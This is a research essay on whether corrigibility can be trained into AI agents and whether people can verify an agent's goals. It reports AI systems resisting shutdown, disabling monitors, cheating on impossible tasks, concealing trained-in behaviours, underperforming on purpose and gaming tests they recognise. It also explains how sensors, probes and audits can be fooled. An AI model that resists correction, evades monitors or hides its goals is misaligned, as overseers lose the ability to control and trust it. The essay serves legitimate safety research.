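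Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values do, but he still expects it, unlike a simple utility function, to be very hard to teach from labelled examples. His debate with Christiano on this included a comparison with arithmetic. It would be hard to train a system to believe that 51 is prime and still do well on other tasks, because the rest of its arithmetic keeps implying that 51 is 3 × 17. Similarly, what an agent learns about achieving things in general keeps implying that it shouldn't let anyone stop it.

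Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, claims that corrigibility is especially hard to train into an AI system and will get harder as systems get smarter. One reason it gives is that corrigibility is meant to be a safety net in new situations, where habits that only looked right in training are most likely to fail. Another is that solving hard problems means getting round obstacles, and the programmers' restrictions are obstacles too. The page concludes that an attempt to build a system that is both very capable and very corrigible will probably break at least one of the two.

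A diamond agent also has to cope with new situations, so only the point about obstacles concerns anti-naturality. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less likely to stay within its limits, which fits the point about obstacles, but OpenAI had not established the cause.

MIRI's confidence also comes from its work on the stop button. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reviews attempts to design one. The agent has one utility function, U1, for following instructions and another, U2, for shutting down cleanly, and pressing the button should switch it from U1 to U2. If a programmer simply adds code that makes the switch, an agent acting on U1 has an incentive to delete that code, because a future in which it pursues U2 scores badly under U1.

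The programmer could instead give the agent a single function that equals U1 if nobody ever presses the button and U2 if somebody does. The agent then has no reason to delete anything, but it still prefers the case in which it expects to score higher. Suppose it expects to score 10 if the button stays unpressed and 6 if someone presses it. It will give up as much as 4 points to keep people away from the button. The programmer can rescale U2 so that the agent expects to score 10 in both cases, but this works only until the agent's circumstances change. If a setback lowers its expected score with the button unpressed to 7, the agent gains 3 points by frightening someone into pressing the button.

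A further fix amounts to making the agent act as if nobody could ever press the button. This gives it a stranger reason to frighten people into pressing the button after setbacks. If every setback led to a press, and presses were impossible, then setbacks would be impossible too. The agent would therefore conclude that it could prevent setbacks by making sure each one led to a press.

MIRI held workshops on how to specify deference mathematically with several mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. MIRI takes this as a sign that deference conflicts with the structure of planning itself. But people can teach an agent things they can't define, and MIRI acknowledges that researchers have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

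In 2021, Alex Turner, who later proposed the plan for a diamond agent, and his colleagues also developed a mathematical argument that most goals favour staying on. As a simplified illustration, suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves five others available. If we shuffle six different values among the six outcomes, the best outcome requires staying on in five-sixths of the possible arrangements. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. It also argues that feasible technical fixes would remove the threat. Both objections apply to the hypothesis about training, because developers choose rewards rather than shuffling values at random, and they can choose rewards that give no extra value to staying on.

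### Is all of corrigibility anti-natural?

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that they were asking different questions. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking how likely an agent trained to be corrigible in one situation is to remain so in another. Christiano said his plan didn't rely on corrigibility carrying over in this way. He wanted to know how much bigger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. Under his plan, developers would search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it not to.

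This makes anti-naturality an overhead that researchers could measure. If a job took a model with 10 billion parameters and doing it corrigibly took 11 billion, the overhead would be 10 per cent. Christiano didn't offer a measurement. His approach also depends on developers finding the bad inputs before an agent meets them in use.

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to MIRI's early work on the subject, argues that only one part of corrigibility is anti-natural, namely not resisting shutdown or a change of goals. By "anti-natural" it means that a designer can't easily express the property as a ranking of final outcomes. A designer can express caution that way, by ranking outcomes higher if they are close to the starting point and easy to reverse. The essay treats building an incorrigible successor as an irreversible disaster, like redirecting an asteroid at the Earth, so a cautious agent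 would avoid both.

Fitting this definition isn't quite the same as opposing the instrumental drives. The goal "be switched off by midnight" can be expressed as a ranking of final outcomes, yet it opposes staying on. "Reach the answer by an honest method" is hard to express that way but has little to do with survival. An experiment that found one of these goals hard to instil wouldn't show whether the other is too.

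A commenter on the essay denied that accepting correction is unnatural. The commenter argued that an agent that wants whatever people want, but is unsure what that is, can treat an order to stop as evidence that it has made a mistake. Another commenter replied that this works only while the agent thinks people know better than it ever will.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answer could depend on capability. An action is worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't. The agent can act at once or ask a person, who answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time. If the person refuses, the result is worth 0.

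| Agent's confidence that people want the action | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 |

The uncertain agent gains a lot by asking, while the well-informed one does slightly better by ignoring people, even though its goal hasn't changed. This does little harm if the agent's confidence is justified. But if it is wrong about what people want and can't detect the error, it stops listening just when it needs correction. In the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, its author similarly argued that the agent has to consider the true goal possible from the start, because otherwise it has a reason to prevent anyone from adding that goal later.

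Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a mathematical reason to expect difficulty in using ordinary rewards to make agents accept shutdown. MIRI listed five requirements for such an agent: it shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent shutdown, doesn't cause it, builds only successors that accept it, and otherwise pursues its goal. Nayebi proves that no single stream of reward can meet all five in every environment of a certain kind, where the agent can rewire its own reward to a permanently high value and some disasters earn a small positive reward.

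Nayebi's alternative uses five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that the task score can never outweigh the safety scores. In the one-round version of the problem, the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for approval. If this is right, corrigibility can be specified, but it is a longer goal than "make diamond", and an agent might find it harder to learn for that reason alone.

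### The comparison Harms proposed

Harms accepts that most goals conflict with corrigibility, which is why he wants corrigibility to be an agent's only goal. But in 2024 he listed how strong anti-naturality is in practice as an open question, and he proposed a test. Researchers would train various models for anti-natural goals and for neutral goals of similar complexity, such as maximising the amount of diamond, and see which were harder to instil. They would then check whether the result held for agents that were capable of general planning and had limited situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what they are and whether they are in training.

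The second stage matters because a small network can learn to avoid an off switch only by hitting one and losing reward, while an agent that understands its situation could avoid an off switch it had never encountered.

Wilbin's write-up of an interview with Harms, recorded on 19 October 2025, reports that essentially no empirical work had followed from Harms's wider proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. Harms expects a conflict because, he says, nearly every training run also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources. No experiment published since then appears to have compared a matched pair of goals. The closest work trains agents to accept shutdown but compares them with agents that were never trained to do so.

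### A reward that treats refusal as free

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for changing almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds a test on language models.

Hudson's agent can refuse any stop request simply by choosing to, and it loses nothing by refusing. An agent with an ordinary goal would then have no reason to use resources to disable the switch. The reward for each action is an estimate of how valuable that action would be if the agent refused, whether or not it does refuse. The agent also gets a small bonus for agreeing to stop, and it maximizes only its immediate reward.

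The table assumes, for illustration, that finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.5, and people always ask the agent to stop.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Works normally and agrees to stop | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplugs the switch, would refuse | 9 | 9 |
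| Unplugs the switch, would agree | 9 | 9.5 |

The best choice moves from the first row to the second, and the agent still works as well as before when nobody interrupts it. But the scheme needs accurate estimates and an official request channel that is hard to tamper with.

Hudson tested this on small networks in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In one, the agent had to cross a tile that sent an official shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time, unless it first pressed a button to disable the tile. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. With the new reward, the agent accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one variant of the grid and 92 per cent in another, about as often as the signal arrived. The four other versions each accepted shutdown in less than 10 per cent of runs. One of these could not refuse, and it pressed the button in about 80 per cent of runs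 when the official tile was the only active one.

Another of the four versions got 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching its destination, so it should have learned to shut down, but it did so in only 9 per cent of runs. This may be because it had too little practice at accepting shutdown, rather than because an anti-natural goal is hard to instil. Every agent began with 512 practice episodes in which it refused every shutdown, and this version could earn the 128 points only by actually accepting one. Hudson's reward gives its bonus whenever the agent chooses to accept requests, even if none arrives, so the agent gets far more practice.

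The other gridworld supports this explanation. An agent picked fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit could trigger an update to its goal. Standard training produced agents that rejected about 95 per cent of updates. With a large reward for accepting, agents accepted 96 per cent of updates when fruit was plentiful but only 74 per cent when it was scarce. Hudson's version kept acceptance between 95 and 98 per cent. Hudson attributes the drop to the reward arriving too rarely. A neutral goal with equally rare rewards might have been just as hard to learn, but Hudson didn't include one.

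Hudson tested language models on the impossible programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and described the goal in a prompt. A second model monitored each model's reasoning and would shut it down if it planned to cheat. When the three tested models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time and almost never tried to disguise their reasoning, though they still cheated in 92 per cent of cases.

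The models followed a goal in their instructions, so this result is about specifying corrigibility and having a model act on it for one task. It doesn't show how hard the goal would be to instil through training. The two prompts being compared also differed in much more than whether the goal opposed shutdown.

### Teaching agents not to mind how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a different way around the problem, which is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers a good short run to a bad short run, and a good long run to a bad long run, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley argues that, given some other conditions, it would never give anything up to change when it gets shut down.

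These preferences have gaps. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short run that scores 7 and a long run that scores 10. If the short run's score drops to 6, the agent still has no preference between the two, although it prefers 7 to 6 when both runs are short. The gaps matter because the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume that an agent can rank any two options.

Thornley and his co-authors train agents in this pattern with a reward that discourages repetition. The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward on attempt number i is

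λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many earlier attempts had the same length. The constant λ is a little below 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent chose the long run on its first four attempts. On the fifth, a perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. Varying the length pays better, and since the agent can't remember what it did, it has to choose at random.

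Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on very simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown, so the agent could choose between a shorter and a longer run. They measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each run length half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the run length it chose.

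| Training method and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The agents with the new reward learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. They did worse on the training grids but better on unfamiliar ones, so their random choices may have prevented overfitting.

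The ordinary agents are the closest this research comes to a group with a matched neutral goal, because their reward uses the same formula with λ and m both set to 1. But they had nothing extra to learn, so their score of 0 on neutrality was expected. The experiment also removes much of the conflict it might have tested. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one, so staying on brings no extra reward. The result shows that designers can avoid a conflict between a goal and the drive to survive, but not how hard it would be to overcome one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that performance here is relative to the length of the run, so an agent can get the top score for usefulness while collecting few coins in total.

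Language models start out with preferences. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one training prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default running time and choose between memos scoring 7 and 6, or request more time and choose between memos scoring 10 and 8. Before training, Qwen put a probability of 0.995 on the longer runs and Llama 0.79. After training on 2,048 prompts of this kind, both models put a probability close to 0.5 on the longer runs in new tasks, and they still chose the better option at whichever length they picked.

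The researchers also tested whether the models would pay to influence their shutdown, which the training prompts had not covered. In one case, a model writing a speech has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when its draft would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent, but this takes time and lowers both scores by 1. The expected score rises from

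0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5.

A model that maximises its expected score would pay, but one that doesn't care when it stops would not, because paying makes its draft worse in either case. Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 before training and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut Qwen's to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. Paying was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards.

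This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can move a language model against the drive to keep running, and that the effect carries over to a somewhat different problem. But the models chose between written options about imaginary tasks, and none could have kept itself running. The study compared each model with itself before training, and both models were the same size. It had no control group trained to choose at random between two things unrelated to shutdown.

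Hudson also doubts that Thornley's pattern of preferences would work well in practice. Such an agent ignores how likely each running time is, so an unlikely case can dominate its decisions. Suppose an action loses 1 point if the agent stops early, which is 99.9 per cent likely, and gains 2 points if it runs on. An agent that gives both cases equal weight takes the action and loses about 1 point on average. Designers could set more sensible weights in advance, but the right ones would vary from job to job.

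### Shutdown tests on finished models

Most other evidence comes from giving a finished model a task and then trying to stop it. Cullen and colleagues cite several experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models resisted shutdown in artificial settings. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who found that an incomplete task can make some leading models resist shutdown.

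Such resistance may have nothing to do with survival. In a July 2025 post cited in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how often agents pursue instrumental behaviours, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked whether ambiguous instructions might explain it. If a user tells a model to finish ten problems and a notice then announces a shutdown after the seventh, the model has two conflicting orders. To test this explanation, researchers could interrupt the same task with an order unrelated to shutdown, such as to leave the last three problems blank. If the model ignored this order as often as the shutdown notice, it would probably be resisting shutdown in order to finish the task.

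Even with that comparison, these tests would measure only how finished models behave. Developers trained those models on different data for different purposes, so the tests can't show whether a goal is hard to instil or nobody tried hard to instil it.

### What a fair comparison would need

Cullen's memo prompts could be used to compare two matched groups of models with little extra work. One group would learn to choose at random between a default running time and a longer one, as before. The other would get the same prompts with the running times replaced by two memo templates, a standard one scoring 7 or 6 and a premium one scoring 10 or 8. The only change to the reward would be that a counts earlier choices of template instead of length.

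The researchers would first have to check that the models started with equally strong preferences for the longer run and for the premium template. They should also check that the models could label examples of both goals equally well. Otherwise one goal might be harder to instil only because the models understood it less.

That pair tests indifference to shutdown. A tougher pair would test whether an agent obeys an instruction that makes it give up other points. The agent earns points for tasks until an instruction arrives. In one version, it earns 15 points for stopping for the rest of the run, but gives up about 10 points of further work. In the other, it earns 15 points for deleting 10 points' worth of finished work and then carrying on. The agent can't spend points, so losing them doesn't make it weaker. Both instructions should arrive equally often in training, given how much rare rewards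 affected Hudson's results. A simple network should learn the two about equally easily. If stopping were harder to learn, that would suggest a cause besides the lost points, such as a habit of persistence from earlier training.

Researchers would then repeat the training on models of several sizes from one family. They would record how many examples the agent needed to learn each goal, how often it failed in new situations, and how much of the goal remained after further training on ordinary work. The table gives invented results for the number of examples, with the ratio to the number for the neutral goal in brackets.

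| Model size (parameters) | Neutral goal | Anti-natural goal: constant gap | Anti-natural goal: growing gap | Anti-natural goal: harder outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8,000 | 12,000 (1.5) | 12,000 (1.5) | 12,000 (1.5) |
| 8 billion | 4,000 | 6,000 (1.5) | 8,000 (2) | 14,000 (3.5) |
| 64 billion | 2,000 | 3,000 (1.5) | 6,000 (3) | 20,000 (10) |

In the column with the growing gap, the anti-natural goal still gets easier as models grow, but proportionally more slowly than the neutral one. The difference between them stays at 4,000 examples, so researchers would need to decide in advance whether to compare differences or ratios. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training for corrigibility gets worse with intelligence fits the last column best. An experiment at a single model size, such as Cullen's, would produce only one row and couldn't distinguish the three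 patterns.

The comparison would also need many training runs. When Cullen and colleagues trained Llama five times, its probability of paying to influence shutdown had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across runs. With that much variation and five runs for each goal, a true gap of 0.05 between goals would be barely larger than the noise. Detecting it reliably would take about 30 runs for each goal at each model size.

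Counting only examples and failures could mislead, because a large model might learn to stop on request quickly and then lose the habit just as quickly during further training. If that training rewards finishing long tasks, it discourages stopping but not using a standard template. Researchers should therefore include some further training that doesn't reward persistence, to find out whether the goal fades by itself or because the training discourages it.

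Anti-natural goals might even be easier than other goals to instil in agents that understand they are in training. If Harms is right, a half-trained diamond agent would resist further training, while a half-trained corrigible agent would allow it. An anti-natural goal could then be harder to start instilling but easier to finish instilling, and tests on small networks would show only the initial difficulty.

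## Can people check which goal a more capable agent has?

Researchers would learn little from matched training runs unless they could find out which goal each agent had learned. This is harder than checking an outcome, because they have to work out what the agent would do in situations nobody has observed, such as when it could take a diamond unnoticed. Both tasks can get harder as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent can produce results that people can't inspect properly, and it may notice when it is being inspected.

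### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. The goal is only to keep the diamond in the vault.

The system contains a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and its predicted video would look just as good.

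To predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The Alignment Research Center's later note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

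The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would match all those answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's description of the room into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

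| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| The diamond is gone but the camera still shows one | No | Yes |

If the training answers cover only the first two rows, they can't distinguish the two reporters. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits better because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they wanted a method that works even in the worst case.

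Installing more cameras protects better against a weak agent than a strong one. Suppose one plan in ten fools any given camera, and the cameras fail independently. Then one plan in a million fools all six cameras in a room. A weak agent that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of coming across one of these, while a strong agent that considers a billion will come across about 1,000.

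The search judges plans by their predicted videos, so it doesn't rule out plans that fool the cameras, and it will prefer them if their videos look slightly better than those of plans that actually protect the diamond. Each extra camera makes the deceptive plans ten times rarer, but an agent that considers ten times as many plans cancels the benefit. A strong planner might also find a single action that affects every camera, so that the cameras no longer fail independently. Christiano and colleagues still recommend many independent sensors, but they think it would be dangerous to need more and more of them to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

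### A proof about honest reporters

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this problem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent itself thinks most likely. For a question about some fact Y, the answer y is honest if

P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other answer y′. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator thinks most likely. The two agents behave alike whenever the evaluator would reach the same conclusion as the agent.

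The theorem covers training methods that assess an agent only by its behaviour and do not favour any agent over another that performs equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere, such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs as well as possible will be an evaluation simulator.

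Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty, and an AI system learns to predict the labels. Even if all the labels are right, the system could have learned to predict which label the engineer would give, not whether the program is correct. It would then approve a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineer to see.

Friedl and colleagues also proved that if an agent has enough information to work out an answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are always true. An honest agent therefore becomes more useful as it grows more capable, but greater capability doesn't make an agent honest.

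The theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely this is. A training process that favours simple solutions might usually find the honest reporter. Developers might also inspect the agent's internal workings, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The proof assumes that people and the agent describe the world with the same set of variables, so it doesn't cover the further problem of ontology shift.

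### Diamonds in short programs

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the vault example into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated thousands of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond in it and a protector and a robber take turns acting. Three measurements stand in for the cameras: the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest, and whether a printed description of the contents mentions a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, for instance because something equally hard has taken its place.

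The researchers gave their detection methods 5,000 simple examples in which the readings were always right. They added 20,000 harder examples without revealing where the diamond was. In a tenth of these, all the readings were falsely positive. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

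One of the better methods used cases where the readings disagreed. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond and the shine reading doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that runs on a model's internal activity, to recognise these cases, then applied it to cases where every reading was positive. Extra sensors can therefore help even when an agent sometimes fools all of them, because the cases where it fools only some show what tampering looks like. An agent skilled enough to fool every sensor whenever it tampered would leave no such examples.

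Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs, but the paper's text and summary table contradict each other on whether those four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. No method came close on stories about an AI system told to make a profit, and the simple methods did best at judging whether ordinary functions were correct. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves and used a different language model for each dataset, so the results don't show how detection changes with capability.

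*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that Fabien Roger also worked on. It tests methods for getting true answers from a model on tasks that people can't grade. Some train on easier tasks that people can grade, and others look for consistent patterns in the model's own judgements.

In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a line saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, which they picked at random. The methods did worse because they partly picked up agreement instead of correctness. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Combining methods helped only somewhat, and none was reliable. A reporter trained this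 way could easily end up tracking what someone believes instead of what is true.

### What a truth probe measures

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same ambiguity on a very small scale. A language model with 9 billion parameters learned a game in which it tells an ally the true value of a secret digit, 0 or 1, and tells a rival the false value. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true digit from the model's internal activity.

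In conversations with an ally, the true digit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with a rival, the two are opposites, and the probe scored 0.006, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored a perfect 1, so the truth was still readable inside the model despite the first probe's low score.

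In another model, two probes had perfect accuracy with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Nobody could have told the probes apart by testing them only on honest conversations.

The remedy required conversations in which the model lied and the researcher knew the truth. Guards at the vault would not know the truth, so they could not label such conversations. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples. In addition, the model's instructions stated the secret digit, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it. When the model had to infer the digit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested lied reliably.

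*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach, which changes the training instead of reading the model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check simple sums, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. During training, they told the model how easily each evaluator could be swayed. Afterwards they told it that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a case that hadn't come up in training. It accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without this information. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The method also depends on people knowing how unreliable their own judgement is. Harris and colleagues could set this exactly, but the owner of a vault would have to guess.

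### Audits for trained-in goals

The question in all of these experiments is whether a statement about the world is true, while the purpose of an audit is to find out what an agent is trying to do. Researchers can test their auditing methods by training a model to pursue a goal they have chosen and asking other people to work out what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective. But people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, and results from one model are weak evidence about others.

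Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

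The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with various tools in addition to chatting with the model.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
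| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last two made the investigator worse. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. Every model in the benchmark had something to find. False admissions would matter more in an audit of a commercial model, because the auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

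The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

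The benchmark doesn't show whether people can check which goal a more capable agent has, because its main results use only one underlying model, with 70 billion parameters, and one investigator. The researchers also didn't compare simple goals with complicated ones. Still, all 14 behaviours have a one-sentence description, and some were far easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17.

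How often a behaviour appears seems to matter more for detecting it than how long its description is. Ordinary conversation is enough to reveal a model that always flatters the user. A model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally, follows an equally short rule, but the investigator rarely found it by chatting because the investigator first has to think of pretending to work at Anthropic. A diamond-maximising agent could be similarly hard to identify if its daily work never involved a choice between diamond and something else.

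### When an agent recognises a test

Tests of behaviour rely on the agent acting in the test as it would elsewhere. If it can tell when it is being tested, the goals "protect the diamond" and "protect the diamond during tests" lead to the same behaviour in every test, just as the two reporters gave the same answers in training.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this weakens the evidence. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent has the wrong goal, and they give it 100 tests. With the right goal it would pass them all. With the wrong goal it would misbehave in 5 per cent of the tests it didn't recognise and in none of those it did. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the chance that it passes all 100 despite having the wrong goal is

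(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))^100.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of a perfect record with the wrong goal | Chance that an agent with a perfect record has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 61% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, people learn nothing from the 100 tests. In the 90 per cent row, running 1,000 tests instead of 100 would make up for the loss, lowering the chance of a wrong goal to about 0.2 per cent. That works only if the agent's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. An agent that has learned to recognise a certain kind of test would recognise all 1,000 tests of that kind.

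A good result is harder to interpret when the agent has recognised the test, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores. Recognising a test isn't evidence of a bad goal, since an agent with the right goal might notice it too. It also doesn't always lead to better behaviour, since some of the models in *Coding or Cheating?* gamed tests they had recognised. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 audit in which auditors who could only see what the models wrote failed to identify the ones that performed badly on purpose.

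### Do the warning signs disappear first?

Harms raised a related worry in November 2025, when he revised his case for corrigibility. He compared developers to engineers whose new engine makes a grinding noise. They take it apart and replace some parts until the noise stops, but that doesn't prove they have fixed the fault. Engineers normally find out by using the engine, but Harms thinks that using a very powerful AI system with the wrong goal could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

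Developers would then have to rely on signs of flaws that they can see before release. Suppose an agent has 20 flaws and their tests can reveal 15. After they correct those 15, the tests find no more flaws, but five remain and the developers have nothing to guide further work. If some corrections removed only the sign of a flaw and not the flaw itself, more than five remain. Harms expects developers to run out of visible flaws long before an agent is corrigible enough to stay that way in new situations or after an ontology shift.

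*AuditBench* gives a direct example of training that suppressed a sign of a flaw without removing the flaw. Before they were trained not to confess, many of the models readily described their hidden behaviour when asked. Afterwards they did so far less often, yet every one still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model. The researchers suppressed this sign deliberately, whereas Harms claims that developers would do so by accident. The benchmark doesn't test how often that happens.

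Harms thinks a good enough theory of how minds work might help developers see what to measure to check an agent's goal. Similarly, an engineer who understands combustion knows to analyse the exhaust even if the engine sounds fine. But Harms doesn't think anyone has such a theory.

Better tools could also make an agent's goal detectable again without a complete theory. One version of the models in *AuditBench* was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 14 when it had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Two of the prompt-writing tools each led to 15 successes.

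*Telling FIBS* (2026) offers further support, reporting that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. The researchers trained their probes on a large, varied collection of statements that are false given the text around them. Labeling these statements requires no knowledge of the model, so the same collection works for many models. The researchers then used the probes, together with a follow-up question, to check each step a tool-using agent took. If probes trained this way remain accurate on stronger agents, developers wouldn't need an example of every lie they want to catch. Jayabahu's result is a reason to test the probes on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

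AI assistance can also fail if the assistant doesn't make good use of the evidence. In *AuditBench*, a tool showed that one model's internal activity involved the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a clue to the model's hidden behaviour of writing answers that fitted only the test cases, but the AI investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use such evidence better. But the agents under investigation will be more capable too, and nobody has yet run the benchmark while increasing the capability of both.

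The benchmark may also make auditing look easier than it is. Each behaviour was trained in separately, and earlier research suggests that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might not be confined to such a small, readable part.
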